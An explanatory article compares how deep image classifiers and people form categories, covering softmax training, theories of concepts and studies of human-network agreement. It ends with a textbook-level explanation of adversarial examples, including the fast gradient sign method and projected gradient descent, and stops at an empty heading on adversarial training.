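# Why deep networks classify images differently from people: statistical categories, human concepts and fragile visual features

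## How an image classifier assigns a label

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat", "school bus" or "pier". Since 2012 the standard tool for it has been the deep neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. People also sort pictures into categories, but they learned their categories by drinking from cups, riding on buses and hearing other people name dogs. Computer scientists and psychologists still dispute whether a network that labels photographs about as accurately as a person has learned the same categories.

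### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a vector, which gives the coordinates of one point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Distance in this space works much as it does on paper, so two images are close together if their numbers differ little. Two copies of a photograph can be far apart if one is shifted a few pixels to the side, even though people would judge them to be nearly identical.

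A classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one score for each class. The simplest kind multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Slides for Stanford's computer-vision course (Stanford, 2025) give the example of a four-pixel image with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant added at the end is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The weights for "dog" give the highest score, 437.9, so the classifier labels the image "dog". In this calculation, "dog" is only the name of the second row of weights.

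A deep network repeats the step in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple non-linear function to them (often one that turns negative numbers into zero) and passes the results on. According to Wichmann and Geirhos's *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), AlexNet, which made the method famous in 2012, had eight layers, more than 650,000 units and 60 million weights. The whole network is still a function that turns an image's pixel values into a thousand scores.

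Scores can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into something that looks like probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function. If sᵢ is the score of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose a network with three classes gives "cat" 2.0, "dog" 1.0 and "ship" 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, and dividing each by that total gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network's label is "cat".

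The three probabilities add up to 1 because the formula forces them to, and a probability of 0.66 for "cat" does not guarantee that 66 out of 100 such pictures show cats. The probabilities also cover only the classes on the list, so unless the designers add a class for "none of these", the classifier has to label a picture of a teapot as a cat, a dog or a ship, possibly with high confidence.

### What training rewards

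The weights start out as random numbers. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing on the labelled examples. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) describe as more or less the de facto standard for neural networks. For one image whose correct class is t, it is

L = −ln pₜ.

In the example above, the loss is 0.42 if the picture shows a cat and 2.32 if it shows a ship. A procedure called stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of training images, calculates how the average loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) derives the rate at which the loss changes with each score. It equals the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is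 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For the cat picture, this gives −0.34 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.10 for "ship", so the cat score should go up and the other two should go down, "dog" more than "ship".

The loss therefore keeps falling as the network assigns more probability to the given label, even after that label has the highest score. Doubling all three scores, to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2, raises the probability of "cat" from 0.66 to 0.86 and lowers the loss from 0.42 to 0.15, although the ranking of the classes stays the same. *Adaptive Sparse Softmax* (2025) calls such training "endless" for this reason. With many classes, the right one also needs a large lead in score. If there are 1,000 classes and all the wrong ones have equal scores, the right one needs a lead of ln 999, about 6.9, just to reach a probability of one half.

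The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to each training image's correct label, and what it leaves out matters more for the comparison with people. For a picture of a cat, a given probability of "cat" produces the same loss whether the remaining probability went to "dog" or to "ship". The loss also does not depend on which pixels the network relied on, or on how small a change to the picture would have changed the answer. Images outside the training set do not contribute to the loss.

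*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small experiment in which a two-layer network learned to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could divide the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just pass between the groups with a gap of 0.1, the network used only the horizontal position. Its loss was close to zero and its confidence was high, but its boundary ran very near the points. Longer training, several standard remedies for overfitting and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

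Once one feature is enough to classify an example, the network's predicted probability is close to the target. The training signal depends on the difference between the two, so almost nothing is left to push the network towards a second feature. An earlier paper, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), found the same effect in pictures of cats and dogs where light intensity also distinguished the two classes. The network learned the light intensity even though the animals' whiskers and outlines were still in the data.

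Both are constructed cases, and the theorem accompanying the 2020 experiment covers only a simplified, linearised network with two classes. *Gradient Starvation* also acknowledges that ignoring weaker features can help if new images share the dominant feature, because the network is then less likely to learn chance patterns in the training set. Adding a penalty on large scores also restored the curved boundary. Still, the result shows that a network can reach near-zero loss while ignoring most of what distinguishes two classes.

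### Class regions and decision boundaries

A trained classifier is also easiest to picture using points on a plane. If each image had only two grey pixels, it could be plotted as a point, with the brightness of the first pixel as its horizontal position and the brightness of the second as its vertical position. Training pictures of cats could be red dots and those of dogs blue dots. The dots would crowd together in some places and never fall in others, because the pictures come from a source that yields certain images often and others hardly ever. The training distribution describes how often the source yields each image, and the dots are a sample from it.

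Training then colours every point on the sheet red or blue, including the blank areas where no dot fell. The red area is the class region of "cat", which contains all the images that the network labels "cat". A stricter definition includes only images that get the label with more than a stated confidence. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude the worked example, which has a confidence of 0.66. The decision boundary is the curve where red meets blue on the sheet. For 224 × 224 photographs, it is a surface of 150,527 dimensions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of images x for which fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x), where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two scores. With more than two classes, the preferred label changes only where the two tied scores are also the highest.

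Many curves would separate the same dots, and the dots alone don't determine which is right. A curve midway between the groups and one that passes very close to the outermost cat dots both classify every training picture correctly.

An image can move in far more independent directions than a point on a sheet of paper, and an ordinary photograph is close to a change of label along dozens of them. Paiton and colleagues took 100 small photographs that their networks classified correctly. For each, they searched for the shortest change that would alter the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, until they had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. For a normally trained network, the changes became visible only somewhere beyond the fiftieth direction. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017)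 reports evidence that the regions are nevertheless connected, so that one can morph any image of a class into any other without the label changing on the way.

### The datasets and the families of networks

Two collections of pictures recur throughout this research. CIFAR-10, which Paiton and colleagues used, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes: six kinds of animal and four of vehicle. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, or only 3,072 numbers, so experiments need little computation. The version of ImageNet that nearly everyone uses has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, which usually serve as the test set. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives the two standard measures of error. Top-1 error is the share of images whose label is not the network's first choice, and top-5 error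 is the share whose label is not among its first five.

ImageNet has classes for more than 100 types of dog but no class "dog", as Mueller (2020) points out in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*. A network trained on it will label an unfamiliar mongrel as something like "Chesapeake Bay retriever", which suggests a precision that the system does not have. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), who relabelled the validation images, report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and that 3.8% show nothing from the list. They also report that the original label typically came from the search query used to find the picture.

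AlexNet belongs to the older family of networks, the convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and applies the same weights at every position, which helps it recognise an object wherever it appears. ResNets, a very deep variety, led the field from 2015 to about 2020, when vision transformers began to replace them. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and passes information between all the patches from the first layer on.

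Either kind of network can learn without class labels. In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the images themselves. For example, the network may have to fill in a hidden part of an image or match two crops of the same photograph. A small classifier trained on labelled images then maps the learned features to class names.

Vision-language models learn from images together with text. CLIP, the best-known early example, has one network that turns a picture into a vector and another that does the same for a sentence. Training on captioned images moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each class ("a photo of a dog") and picks the class whose sentence vector is closest to the picture's, using similarity in place of a score. More recent multimodal language models, such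 as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answer in words.

### Accuracy against people

These systems do very well by the usual measures. AlexNet's top-5 error on ImageNet was 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best method of the year before, and Wichmann and Geirhos report that the lowest error was under 1% by 2023.

How well people classify images compared with networks depends a good deal on who is tested. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) estimated human top-5 error at 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for the network GoogLeNet. The human estimate came from one practised annotator. A second annotator, tested on a smaller sample, had an error of 12.0%. A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network error of 4.94%, the first published claim to have passed human performance on the challenge. The same paper warned that this did not show that machines recognise objects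 better than people in general.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) is probably the most careful comparison of people and networks. Five of the researchers trained themselves on the 1,000 classes, using a 400-page guide and advice from a dog-show judge, and then labelled 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An answer counted as correct if it named any listed class that appeared in the picture. The five scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best network, which had also trained on a billion Instagram images, scored 95.5%. The sample is too small to clearly separate the best person from the best network. People had trouble with animals, especially dog breeds, but on the 590 classes of inanimate objects the best person was right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the best network.

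Later networks have improved on this, and some of their apparent errors are errors in the labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined the remaining mistakes of models that scored about 97% on a multi-label test and judged nearly half of those mistakes to be valid answers. The human labels used as the reference are not fully reliable either. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that when the Prague group's annotators reviewed their hardest images, they accepted the label from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, or added it to their own in about half of the cases.

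"When Does Dough Become a Bagel?" found that about 40% of the models' mistakes on ordinary photographs were obviously wrong to human reviewers. The gap between networks and people widens on less ordinary images. When Volkov and colleagues cropped the ImageNet images tightly around each object, the accuracy of EVA-02, their best network on whole pictures, fell from 91.4% to 58.0%, though some of the crops show small background objects that a person would also find hard to identify. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a test in which other researchers searched for awkward camera angles. Most of the networks fell from 70–80% correct to below 20%, on views that people recognise at a glance. Wichmann and Geirhos also altered each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, and a standard ResNet then labelled the picture "African crocodile". They conjecture that no change that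 small could mislead a person in the same way, but this is not known for certain.

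## Statistical categories, experiential categories and the argument that they differ

One explanation for why the network classified the bananas as a crocodile is that its category "banana" differs from a person's. The network's category is a region of image space, while a person's is a kind of fruit that grows, ripens, peels and tastes sweet. The two categories cover nearly the same photographs, and on this view the mistake comes from an image where the two differ.

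Two working labels, neither of them a standard term, make the idea more precise. A *statistical category* is the set of inputs that a system groups together because a rule fitted to examples puts them on the same side of a boundary. An *experiential category* is a kind that someone knows through perception, action, use, beliefs about causes, and naming.

The definitions differ in what determines whether something belongs to a category. If "banana" gets a ResNet's highest score, the picture is in the network's category, and the network has no further test to apply. A person who mistakes a wax banana for a real one can discover the error by biting into it. Someone can also have both kinds of category, recognising bananas at a glance by a rule fitted to the thousands they have seen and using their other knowledge only when the glance misleads them. Much of the dispute is about how far human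 recognition works this way.

### Theories of concepts

The oldest theory holds that every concept has a definition. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, tests this theory on "chair". A definition that requires four legs, an upright back and a flat surface that can support a seated person excludes three-legged chairs, backless chairs and beanbags. If the definition requires only the supporting surface, it also includes tables and desks.

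In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that natural categories have no defining features and that their members share a family resemblance. Prototype theory, which grew out of this work, treats a concept as a summary of the members someone has seen. A new object belongs to the category to the degree that it resembles the summary. This explains why penguins seem poor examples of birds. Exemplar models, from the same decade, instead assume that people compare a new object with all the individual members they remember.

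Both of these theories treat human categories as statistical. In each, a person collects observed features and sorts new things by similarity, which is fairly close to what a classifier does. So the findings that matter for contrasting people with networks are the ones these theories struggle to explain.

Asplin describes a typicality experiment by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in which people rated examples of categories from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). A cherry scored 1.7 as a fruit and a coconut 4.8, while 3 scored 1.6 as an odd number and 447 scored 3.7. Yet every participant agreed that it made no sense to ask about 447's degree of membership. People can apparently regard something as both a poor example and a full member, whereas a classifier's softmax gives a single number. The most representative member is also not always the average one. In *Is the most representative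 skunk the average or the stinkiest?*, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2019) tested 669 people aged five and over and found that young children preferred extreme members, such as the very fastest cheetah.

In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin objected that explaining concepts by similarity alone leaves out the role of explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* gives their example of a man who jumps into a swimming pool at a party with his clothes on. Onlookers conclude that he is drunk because that would explain what he did, even though jumping into pools isn't something people would list as a typical feature of drunks. On this view, a concept is a small theory about what causes what, or at least part of one.

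Later experiments fit the idea. People who were told that a virus had caused a patient's cough judged that patient more similar to one with a runny nose from the same virus than to one with the same cough from a different virus. People also learned an invented category more easily when its features made sense together (made in Norway, heavily insulated, white, drives on glaciers, has treads). A well-known difficulty with the theory is that if a concept consists of the beliefs around it, a change of belief changes the concept. A child and a biologist may then not share the concept of a living thing, and there would be no single human category to compare a network with.

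The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson (1999), in *The Embodied Mind*, a chapter of *Philosophy in the Flesh*, define an embodied concept as a neural structure that is part of the brain's system for sensing and moving, or makes use of it. For objects, they rely on Rosch's finding that people favour the middle level in hierarchies such as furniture, chair and rocking chair. "Chair" is the highest level at which one mental image can stand for the whole category, the members share an overall shape, and people use similar movements to interact with them. People know how to sit down on a chair, for example, but no single movement suits furniture in general. Most of people's knowledge is also at this middle level.

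The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that grounding a category directly requires action. His short piece from December 2025, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, describes direct grounding as learning a category by trial and error, with corrective feedback, until one can do the right thing with the right kind of thing. A forager who learns which mushrooms to eat would be an example. Once a learner has grounded enough words this way, perhaps as few as 1,000, they can learn the rest from definitions. A classifier also gets corrective feedback in training, but in Harnad's terms it only receives inputs and names them, without having to act on the objects themselves.

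*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) draws the closest distinction to the one between statistical and experiential categories. It contrasts pattern recognition, in which learning means finding features shared by examples with the same label, with model building, in which learning means constructing a model of the world that explains what the learner sees. Model building produces richer concepts, which have many uses. After one look at an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle, a person can pick out others like it, sketch new ones, divide it into parts and combine it with something else.

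Lake and colleagues also report a test with handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. After seeing one example of a new character, people had a 4% error rate in recognising another example of it. The best convolutional networks had an error rate of about 23% after training on five other alphabets, and still two to three times the human rate after training on thirty. Those networks are about a decade old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Lake and colleagues did not regard the gap as a limit on neural networks in principle. They expected that future networks might build models, and thought pattern recognition could speed up a model-builder's inferences.

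### Generative models and understanding

Two other distinctions are easy to mistake for this one. One is technical. An ordinary classifier is a discriminative model, which goes straight from a picture x to the probability of a label y, written P(y|x). A generative model learns how probable each picture is within a class, P(x|y), and how common each class is, P(y). It can then classify by Bayes' rule:

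P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / Σ P(x|y′) P(y′),

where the sum runs over all the classes y′.

A system that can produce new images of cats as well as label them may still have learned everything from pictures, so this ability doesn't show that it has something closer to a human concept. Lake and colleagues point out that some generative networks produce convincing handwritten digits by steps that bear little resemblance to writing. Only some generative models follow, even roughly, the process that produces the data in the real world. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) note in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* that prototype theory is mathematically equivalent to a classifier that treats each category as a Gaussian cloud of points. Such a classifier is a generative model, but it does not represent causes. Generative training might still bring a network's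 answers closer to people's, but only experiments can establish that.

The other distinction is between systems that understand and systems that don't. Harnad argues that language models simulate understanding by recombining sentences from people whose words were grounded. Even if he is right, a system without understanding could still sort every picture as people do, and two people who understand "fruit" can disagree about whether a tomato is one. Harnad also accepts that a person can learn a new category from a language model's definition, even though the model has no grounding. Researchers therefore don't need to agree on what understanding is before testing whether a network and a person group the same things together.

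### The raccoon and the chair

In studies that the psychologist Frank Keil published in 1989, children heard a story in which surgeons dye a raccoon to look like a skunk and operate on it so that it smells like one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five-year-olds thought that it had become a skunk, seven-year-olds were less willing to agree, and nine-year-olds were nearly sure that such a change was impossible. Another story described an animal that looked and acted like a horse but had a cow's insides, cow parents and cow babies. Five-year-olds called it a horse, seven-year-olds leaned towards calling it a cow, and adults were almost certain that it was a cow.

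If the disguise was good, an image classifier and an adult who saw only a photograph of the altered raccoon would both label it "skunk". The example is therefore no evidence that people *see* differently from networks. But an adult treats looking like a skunk as evidence of being one. A story about surgeons altering the animal can outweigh that evidence for the adult, whereas an image classifier has only the appearance to go on.

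Adults may also be less firm about this than Keil's results suggest. Keil's interviews were open-ended, and the interviewer knew the hypothesis. Asplin repeated the study with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, using a script and an interviewer who did not know the hypothesis. An answer scored 1 if the participant thought the thing had changed its kind and 3 if they thought it was still what it had been. For familiar natural things, seven-year-olds averaged 1.02, ten-year-olds 1.35 and adults only 1.78. If every adult answer had scored either 1 or 3, an average of 1.78 would mean that about four in ten favoured the original kind. Adults favoured the original kind more, averaging 2.27, when asked what sort of offspring the thing would have.

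The sample is small, but it suggests that "is a skunk" has a looser sense, in which looks are enough, and a stricter one. One adult called a disguised tarsier (a small rainforest animal) a koala because it looked like one, then immediately decided that it was probably still a tarsier. Only about 5% of adult answers included such a reversal.

In this thought experiment, a full-size chair is made of folded paper and would collapse under anyone who sat on it. A person and a network would both label a photograph of it "chair". Once the person learns what it is made of, whether that label is still correct depends on which theory of artefacts is right. If a chair is something that can hold a sitter, neither the paper chair nor a wooden chair with a rotten leg is one. Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman proposed in 2004 that people group artefacts by their history, their users' intentions, their physical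 structure and the events they take part in. By that account, the rotten chair would still be a chair, since a carpenter made it for sitting on, but the paper one would be doubtful. Ordinary speech seems to make the same distinction, since people would call the first a "broken chair" and the second a "model of a chair".

An artefact's category seems to depend more on its present form than an animal's does. All of Asplin's participants eventually agreed that the altered artefacts, such as an umbrella remade as a flag, had become something new. Asplin also cites Medin and Shoben's finding that most people think a straightened banana is still a banana but a straightened boomerang is a stick.

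The raccoon and chair examples don't explain the crocodile example, in which the person and the network had only the same picture. Use and cause can matter in such a case only if they affect which *visible* features people rely on. Lakoff and Johnson suggest how they might. The way an object's parts fit together affects both its overall shape and how someone grips it, sits on it or climbs into it. A learner who has to use chairs would then have good reason to attend to their shape and ignore the upholstery, whereas a classifier has no such reason if both predict the label equally well. Much of the argument that follows depends on this link from action to vision, which is a hypothesis about people and could turn out to be false.

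### The argument and the objections to it

The case for expecting networks and people to differ has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards a network for correct answers on the training distribution.
2. Many rules earn that reward equally, and nothing in the reward favours the rule that people use.
3. Use, cause and naming also constrain human categories.
4. So networks and people should agree on ordinary photographs and part on others.

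For a classifier trained on labels, the premise about reward does little more than describe the loss. But many current networks learn from other tasks. A network that fills in the hidden half of a photograph needs more information about chairs than their name, and one that matches pictures with captions learns from text by people who have used chairs. Harnad calls the use of such text "cheating", since the knowledge in it comes from other people's experience. That may be a fair complaint about understanding, but whose experience the text records matters less for where a category boundary falls. If text carries enough information about use and cause, a network could acquire some of the human constraints from it. The premise then holds only in a weaker form, in which training scores a network only on some collection of pictures or text.

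Many rules can fit the same training set equally well. If every cat in the set has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, and no other animal has either, then four rules classify the set perfectly: "cat means cat-shaped", "cat means cat-furred", "cat means both" and "cat means at least one". They differ only on images of animals with a cat's shape but not its fur, or its fur but not its shape. In general, if k yes-or-no features always agree in training, the training set contains only two of the 2ᵏ possible combinations. Each of the other 2ᵏ − 2 could get either label, so 2^(2ᵏ − 2) rules fit perfectly. There are 4 such rules for two features, 64 for three and more than a billion for five. Real features agree less perfectly, so real training sets rule out more rules than this.

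Mueller infers that researchers could perhaps train classifiers just as easily on categories quite unlike human ones. When a network's categories resemble ours, the resemblance may come from the people who designed the training set. Mueller argues this without measuring it in an experiment.

The objection is that a network is more likely to learn some of the billion rules than others. Its architecture favours some of them. A convolutional network, for example, tends to find patterns that can occur anywhere in a picture. The training procedure also favours some rules, as does photographers' habit of usually putting the object in the middle. These facts show that the premise as stated is too weak for the conclusion, because the reward could be neutral while these other influences push the network towards the human rule.

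The defender of the argument must therefore add that the other influences don't push hard enough in that direction. Lake and colleagues argue that whenever a learner goes far beyond its data, prior constraints must supply the rest. They suggest that in people these constraints come from infants' early expectations about objects and agents, together with previously learned concepts. In the gradient-starvation experiment, the network's own bias led it to rely on the single easiest feature instead of the fuller rule. Whether this is typical of networks trained on photographs is an empirical question, and probably the main one in the dispute.

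Experiments suggest that names guide people's inferences from an early age. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments with three pictures, such as a leaf, an insect shaped like a leaf, and a small black insect. When children of two and a half are told that both insects are "bugs" and that one of the three has some hidden property, they extend the property to the thing with the same name rather than the one that looks similar. Toddlers of 16 to 21 months show a similar tendency when they imitate a toy animal's behaviour with another toy.

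But people also learn from statistics. Five-year-olds judge the raccoon by its looks, and many adults seem to do the same when asked a quick question. Keil gave associations a lasting role, as the raw material for theories and as a fallback for cases that theories don't cover. This is consistent with the premise, which is only that use, cause and naming also constrain human categories. In most comparisons with networks, however, people glance at a photograph and pick a word, and it is much less clear how much use, cause and naming constrain that choice.

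### Buckner's defence of network abstraction

The philosopher Cameron Buckner questions the contrast between statistical and experiential categories. People have long supposed that abstraction makes a concept more than a collection of examples, and Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* argues that deep convolutional networks perform a kind of abstraction that empiricist philosophers described but could not explain.

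The problem goes back to John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this, since nobody can picture a triangle with inconsistent properties. He and David Hume proposed that people reason with particular triangles and let them stand for the rest. This requires a way to choose suitable triangles and ignore their irrelevant details, which Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

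Buckner's answer is a process he calls transformational abstraction. A network starts with pictures of particular chairs, which differ in size, position, angle and other ways that don't affect whether they are chairs. Engineers call these differences nuisance variation. Each layer combines linear and non-linear steps to produce a new description that nuisance variation affects less. After many layers, the descriptions of chairs that began far apart in image space lie close together. No single description has to contain inconsistent features, which resolves Locke's puzzle. Buckner holds that the process also works in reverse, from the abstract description to particular examples, which resolves Hume's puzzle. He argues that the cortex of mammals does something similar.

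If this is right, a network's "chair" is an abstraction from experience, and a category can be both statistical and human. But Buckner presents abstraction as only one component of intelligence, and he sets aside concepts in the stricter sense that requires shared standards of correctness. The raccoon and paper chair examples depend on such standards. His account also doesn't specify which variation a particular network has learned to treat as irrelevant. The networks that failed on awkward camera angles, for instance, had not fully abstracted from viewpoint.

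### Predicting people's answers from network features

Battleday and colleagues combined the psychologists' models with the networks to predict the whole spread of people's answers to each image, including how often they would call a horse a deer. They showed the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, enlarged to 160 × 160 pixels, to 2,570 people online. Each person sorted 200 images into the ten categories, which gave 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. On average, people chose the official label 95% of the time. They were unanimous on about a third of the images and sharply divided on a small number, most often between cat and dog, horse and deer, or car and truck.

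Each picture first became a list of features. The researchers compared five sources of these: raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, a generative network trained without labels, and two networks trained on CIFAR-10's labels, a small version of AlexNet (82% correct) and the newer DenseNet (93%). A prototype or exemplar model then turned the features into predicted answers. The distance between a picture y and a point z is

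d(y, z) = Σₖ (yₖ − zₖ)² / σₖ²,

where k runs over the features and a large σₖ makes feature k count for less. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance. In the prototype model, z is the average member of category i, and the similarity is Sᵢ = exp(−d). The exemplar model adds up the similarities to all 1,000 known members. The predicted share of people who choose category i is

pᵢ = Sᵢ^γ / Σⱼ Sⱼ^γ,

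where γ sets how decisive people are. With only three categories, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and γ = 1, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling γ raises the first to 0.87.

In the prototype model, this formula is a softmax with −γd as the score. A leading theory of human categorisation therefore has the same mathematical form as the last step of an image classifier, and the two differ in their input features.

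The choice of features affected the results far more than the choice of psychological model. Features from the two networks trained with labels predicted people's answers well, while pixels, edge descriptions and features from the network trained without labels predicted them poorly. The psychological models also predicted people's answers better than DenseNet's output probabilities did, mainly for the about 1,200 pictures on which people disagreed. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer 3% more often than the network alone.

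Prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, although decades of laboratory work with simple artificial shapes had favoured exemplars. Simulations suggested that the difference comes from the number of dimensions. With few dimensions, only an exemplar model can follow a complicated boundary, but with many, a simple boundary does nearly as well. Battleday and colleagues caution that the result may partly reflect training, which shapes a network's final features so that flat boundaries separate the classes. However, the same result held for raw pixels, which training does not shape.

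The study is good evidence that networks and people agree on ordinary photographs, including on which ones are borderline, but it does not show that they classify them by the same process. The better models reweighted the network's features to fit human answers, so the information was present but the network had not weighted it as people do. The researchers tested each model on pictures left out of the fitting, so the fit was not just memorisation. The features that worked best came from networks that had learned the same ten human labels, as Mueller would expect. The network trained without labels was an early generative one, so we can infer little from its poor performance about more recent self-supervised training.

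All the pictures also came from the same source as the training set. Participants chose from ten buttons, so they could not answer that a thing looked like a horse but was really a cow.

### Predictions for odd inputs

Suppose first that the difference is one of kind, and that people's categories depend on use and cause, which pictures alone cannot supply. Networks should then make confident errors on images that separate features that normally occur together, and the errors should look senseless to people. Given an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, people should classify it by shape, which bears on what a thing can do, while a network should use whichever feature was easiest to learn. Higher accuracy on ordinary photographs should do little to close the gap, because it further rewards the same way of classifying. A different sort of experience, such as handling objects or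 watching what happens to them, should help.

On the rival view, people and networks both learn statistical categories, but from different data and with different built-in preferences. Both views predict disagreement on odd images, so we cannot tell which is right from strange errors alone. If the rival view is right, the gap between people and networks should narrow as training sets grow larger and more varied, even for networks that never physically interact with objects. People should also make some of the networks' mistakes, especially when they see an image only briefly. Features that seem meaningless to people may be real regularities in photographs that human vision does not use.

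Networks trained on images and text fall between the two views. If such a network classified odd images as people do, that would be strong evidence that drawing the human category boundary doesn't require a body. Naming and what people have written about use and cause would remain possible sources of that boundary.

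## Adversarial examples and the size of a network's class regions

The photograph of bananas that a ResNet labelled "African crocodile" is an adversarial example: an image that someone has altered on purpose, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network mislabels it. For an exact definition, let x be an image of D pixel values between 0 and 1 that the network labels correctly. An adversarial example is an image x + δ for which

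the top label of x + δ is wrong, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to D.

Here δ is a list of D changes, one for each pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε is the most any value may change. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets every value move by one step. The usual budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 3% of the range, and 4/255 on ImageNet. Some tests limit the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of its largest entry.

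Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples in 2013, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would move a photograph into a chosen class, and got a network to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of seminar notes, highlights a comparison from their work on handwritten digits, in which changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.063 cut accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 left it at 51%. The direction of a change therefore matters more than its size. The altered images also raised the error rates of other networks, including some trained on different data.

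A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy found a much faster way to make adversarial examples. One of their examples, a photo of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" after a change nobody could see, became the standard illustration of the problem. They also proposed an explanation that uses only school algebra.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose that a network has only two classes, "banana" and "crocodile", and that the log-odds between them (the logarithm of one probability divided by the other) are a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x plus a constant. Adding δ to the image changes the log-odds by

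w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_Dδ_D.

An attacker who wants to lower the log-odds can choose each δᵢ separately. The term wᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ uses the whole budget and has the opposite sign to wᵢ, which makes it −ε|wᵢ|. The worst change therefore lowers the log-odds by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|) = ε‖w‖₁.

For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, D is 150,528. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, ‖w‖₁ is about 1,505, and a budget of ε = 1/255 lets the attacker move the log-odds by about 5.9. That is enough to lower the probability of "banana" from 0.95 to 0.05. If the attacker instead picks each sign at random, most of the terms cancel. With weights all of size 0.01, the log-odds typically move by ε × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015, and the probability of "banana" stays at about 0.95. Both attacks change every pixel value by one step, but choosing the signs according to the weights has about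 388 times the typical effect of choosing them at random.

The aligned change would move the log-odds by only 0.12 in a network with 3,072 inputs and weights of the same size. But a network with fewer inputs would usually need larger weights to reach the same scores, so small images aren't necessarily safer.

This calculation does not depend on what bananas are. A classifier that added up many small pieces of evidence in this way would be vulnerable whatever kind of experience it had learned its weights from. So adversarial examples do not by themselves show that the network lacks an experiential category.

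Real networks are not linear, however. Each pixel still has a slope, the rate at which the log-odds change with its value, but the slopes differ from one image to the next. Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method calculates the slopes only once, at the original image, and moves every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent, the usual stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. If a step takes a pixel more than ε from its original value, the method moves it back to that limit.

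If a network were linear within the budget, one step would find the worst change. Repeated steps do considerably better, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) count this as evidence against linearity as a full explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues found around each photograph are also evidence against it. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine boundaries between the correct class and the others, so it could have at most nine such directions at right angles to one another. Linearity explains how such a small change can have a large effect, but real decision boundaries are also curved.

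### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

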